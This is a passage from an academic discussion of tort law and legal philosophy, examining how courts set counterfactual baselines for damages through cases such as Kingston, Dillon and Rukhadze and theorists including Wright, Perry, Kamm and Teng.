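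Wright's main example is *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927). A fire for which a railway company was responsible merged with a second fire of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin said that the company could escape liability by proving that the second fire had a natural cause. The company could not prove this, so it had to pay. Under the test of causation Wright uses for the first step, each fire was a cause because it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to burn the property down. The origin of the other fire matters only at the second step.

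Wright would make the defendant prove the second step to a very high standard. A mere probability that the harm would have happened anyway isn't enough. Once Nadia had shown that the doctor's breach contributed to her injury, a 55 per cent chance that she would properly have gone untreated would no longer excuse the doctor. Wright quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who said of a wrongdoer in this position, "let him unravel the casuistries resulting from his wrong." This is a fair way to allocate uncertainty, but it doesn't help Phil, because it is certain what Knight would have done and Knight could prove it.

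The baseline also includes money that the victim would have received from other people. In one of Wright's examples, a badly built dam bursts and the flood destroys a house that a lightning fire was about to reach. An uninsured homeowner has no claim, because he would have lost the house anyway. But if he was insured against fire but not floods, the flood has cost him the insurance money, and the dam's owner must pay.

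The *Tithe Case* of 1506 is similar. A man moved a parson's corn from a field, where somebody's trespassing cattle were about to eat it, to the parson's barn, where it perished. He meant well, but he had to pay for the corn. If the cattle had eaten it, their owner would have owed the parson its value. By moving it, the man exposed the parson to a loss for which nobody else would be liable.

This suggests an explanation that relies less on morality for why courts exclude other wrongs. Suppose a broken hand costs Lena £30,000. If Vince had not hit her, a stranger would have, and she could have claimed £30,000 from the stranger. Because Vince hit her, she has the same broken hand but no such claim, so she is £30,000 worse off unless he pays. The ordinary rule therefore already gives her £30,000, as long as we count her claims among her assets. Nadia's case has the same result, because a patient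 whose doctor visits and treats her carelessly can sue for the careless treatment.

This explanation accounts for a good deal, but probably not everything. A claim against the other wrongdoer is worth only what he can pay, and courts don't usually ask whether he could. The explanation also assumes that Lena could recover the full £30,000 from the stranger, who would have an excuse of his own if Vince was ready to hit her.

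*Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1990) raises the same doubt in a case about a defendant's own further conduct. A woman who smoked Liggett's cigarettes from 1942 to 1968 later died of cancer. Federal law barred any claim that the company had failed to warn smokers after 1965, so she had no claim for the later period that could count as an asset. The appeal court thought it unfair for Liggett to escape liability for its conduct before 1966 merely because its later conduct might also have been enough to cause the cancer. Wright concludes that a wrong should still count as a wrong here even if the law makes the wrongdoer immune. Of his cases, this is probably the closest to Knight's, although the court said only that the later conduct *might* have been enough.

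### Setting benefits against the injury

The no-worse-off limitation applies only to harm that would have happened anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy playing on a bridge lost his balance, grabbed a power company's badly placed wire and died of the shock. The court said that if the fall would have killed him, the company would not be liable for his death. If it would only have crippled him, the company would owe the value of a crippled life.

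Wright treats a benefit differently. A careless driver breaks a traveller's leg, and she misses a plane that crashes and kills everyone on board. Her leg would not have been broken in the same way without the driver, and Wright thinks he must pay for it even though he saved her life. People generally can't charge for a favour nobody requested, so it would be strange if someone who injured her in the process could charge for it by deducting its value from her damages. By this reasoning, Knight can't deduct the value of Phil's arms, even in the version where a bus was about to hit him.

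The two cases are hard to distinguish. The traveller would otherwise have died and earned nothing, so she would have lost the wages she misses while her leg heals anyway. *Dillon* suggests that the driver need not pay for them, but the argument about favours suggests that he must. Her pain and medical bills are easier to decide, because she would have had neither if she had died.

### Harm and compensation as separate questions

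The case of the doomed plane also troubled Joel Feinberg, because his counterfactual test seemed to imply that the driver did the traveller no harm. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, thinks it is a mistake to expect one test to settle both harm and compensation. Like Zhou, he holds that harm is historical, meaning that it is judged against the victim's earlier condition. Compensation is a separate question, and the answer often depends on what would have happened otherwise.

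Perry varies *Kingston* so that A's fire burns down B's house and also uses up the fuel in the path of a second fire, which would have reached the house at the same moment. B was never worse off than he would have been without A's fire, yet Perry finds it indisputable that A harmed B. Under the law, whether A must pay damages depends on whether somebody wrongfully set the second fire, and Perry thinks this is right. He says a loss like the burnt house is simply what people mean by harm, and he rejects calling it mere "protoharm" until we have checked what would have happened otherwise.

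Perry's separation of harm from compensation works well for people like Bob, who never receive what they are owed. Perry allows that a person may be due compensation for the breach of a duty to put her in a certain position even if nothing about her has become worse, so the clerk could owe Bob the value of a set without having harmed him. The separation works less well in cases where someone prevents a patient from recovering. Perry suggests, very tentatively, that this worsens the body's natural potential to heal, and he admits that his suggestion comes close to reintroducing the counterfactual test.

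In Phil's case, the separation only moves the difficulty, as Unruh's did. If what Knight owes depends on what would have happened otherwise, we must again take the dismemberment into account when we work out the damages.

Frances Kamm, who devised the puzzle about Ned and the trolley, offers a reason for leaving it out in *Baselines and Compensation* (2003), a paper from the same symposium. She starts from a suggestion she finds in Leo Katz's work. Suppose you break a man's leg and so keep him off the doomed plane. If you would have been permitted to do this knowing about the crash, perhaps you owe him nothing even if you didn't know about it. A careless driver who broke the man's leg would then owe him no more than a rescuer who did so to save him.

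Kamm thinks this gives too much weight to what would have happened. Suppose John will soon die of a disease, and Sam is about to kill him by careless driving. John can save himself only by killing Sam. If only the amount of life John stands to lose counts, he would seem to have less right to defend himself than a healthy person, which is hard to accept.

She proposes instead that the threatened event should lower the baseline only if it helps to explain the actual injury. A rescuer breaks the man's leg because the plane is going to crash, so we compare the broken leg with death. The careless driver's collision has nothing to do with the plane, so we compare the broken leg with a healthy one. Kamm adds that the injury must be an appropriate response to the threat. If news of the coming crash makes a driver so nervous that he runs someone over, the crash helps to explain the injury but doesn't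 excuse it.

That condition deals neatly with Knight's case. His urge to dismember Phil may help explain the choking, since he was holding himself back from something worse. But if he was free to walk away, choking Phil was not an appropriate response to his own urge.

However, Kamm's proposal doesn't describe the law. Jobling's disease had nothing to do with his accident, so on her view it should not have lowered the baseline, yet the House of Lords let his employer stop paying. Either that decision was unfair to him, or being liable for an injury is different from having to pay for years of earnings that the victim would have lost anyway. The second answer is attractive because it would let Phil's claim rest on what Knight did to him, while still letting a court take into account that a disease would have ended his career in March.

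### The maxim about profiting from one's own wrong

Lawyers who object to the discount often cite the maxim that no one may profit from his own wrong. The maxim fits best where a court takes away a gain. A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee or company director, has to put someone else's interests before his own. If he profits from disloyalty, a court can order him to hand over the profit, a remedy called an *account of profits*.

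Suppose a director secretly takes a deal for himself and makes £1 million, then shows that he would otherwise have resigned properly and made the same amount. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), Lord Burrows reasoned that a fiduciary can't use this argument. Teng reports that he relied on "principle and policy". The policy concern is presumably that people who look after other people's money face constant temptation, and would have less to fear if they could keep a secret profit by describing an honest way of making it.

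So the director can't defeat this claim for profits by pointing to a lawful alternative, even one that would defeat a claim for loss. *Rukhadze* is therefore stricter than the no-advantage principle, which only stops him from citing his own wrong. The case is weak evidence for the principle, because its strictness may depend on the special position of fiduciaries.

The maxim is too broad to be a general rule about damages. The second driver in *Performance Cars* saved the price of a repair because someone else had been careless first, and the Australian fraudster in *Berry* could rely on what it would lawfully have done. The maxim also doesn't settle Knight's case. He made no money by choking Phil, and he profits from a discount only if he owed the full amount to begin with, which is the point in dispute.

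Teng's objection to hypothetical wrongs is more useful, because it doesn't depend on any gain. Knight will never have to compensate anyone for dismembering Phil, since he didn't do it. If he could cite the dismemberment in his defence, a wrong nobody can sue him for would defeat the claim for the wrong he committed. Teng admits that a defendant who cites a hypothetical illness also relies on something that never happened. But an illness would not have given Phil a claim against anyone, while dismemberment would have given him a larger claim against Knight.
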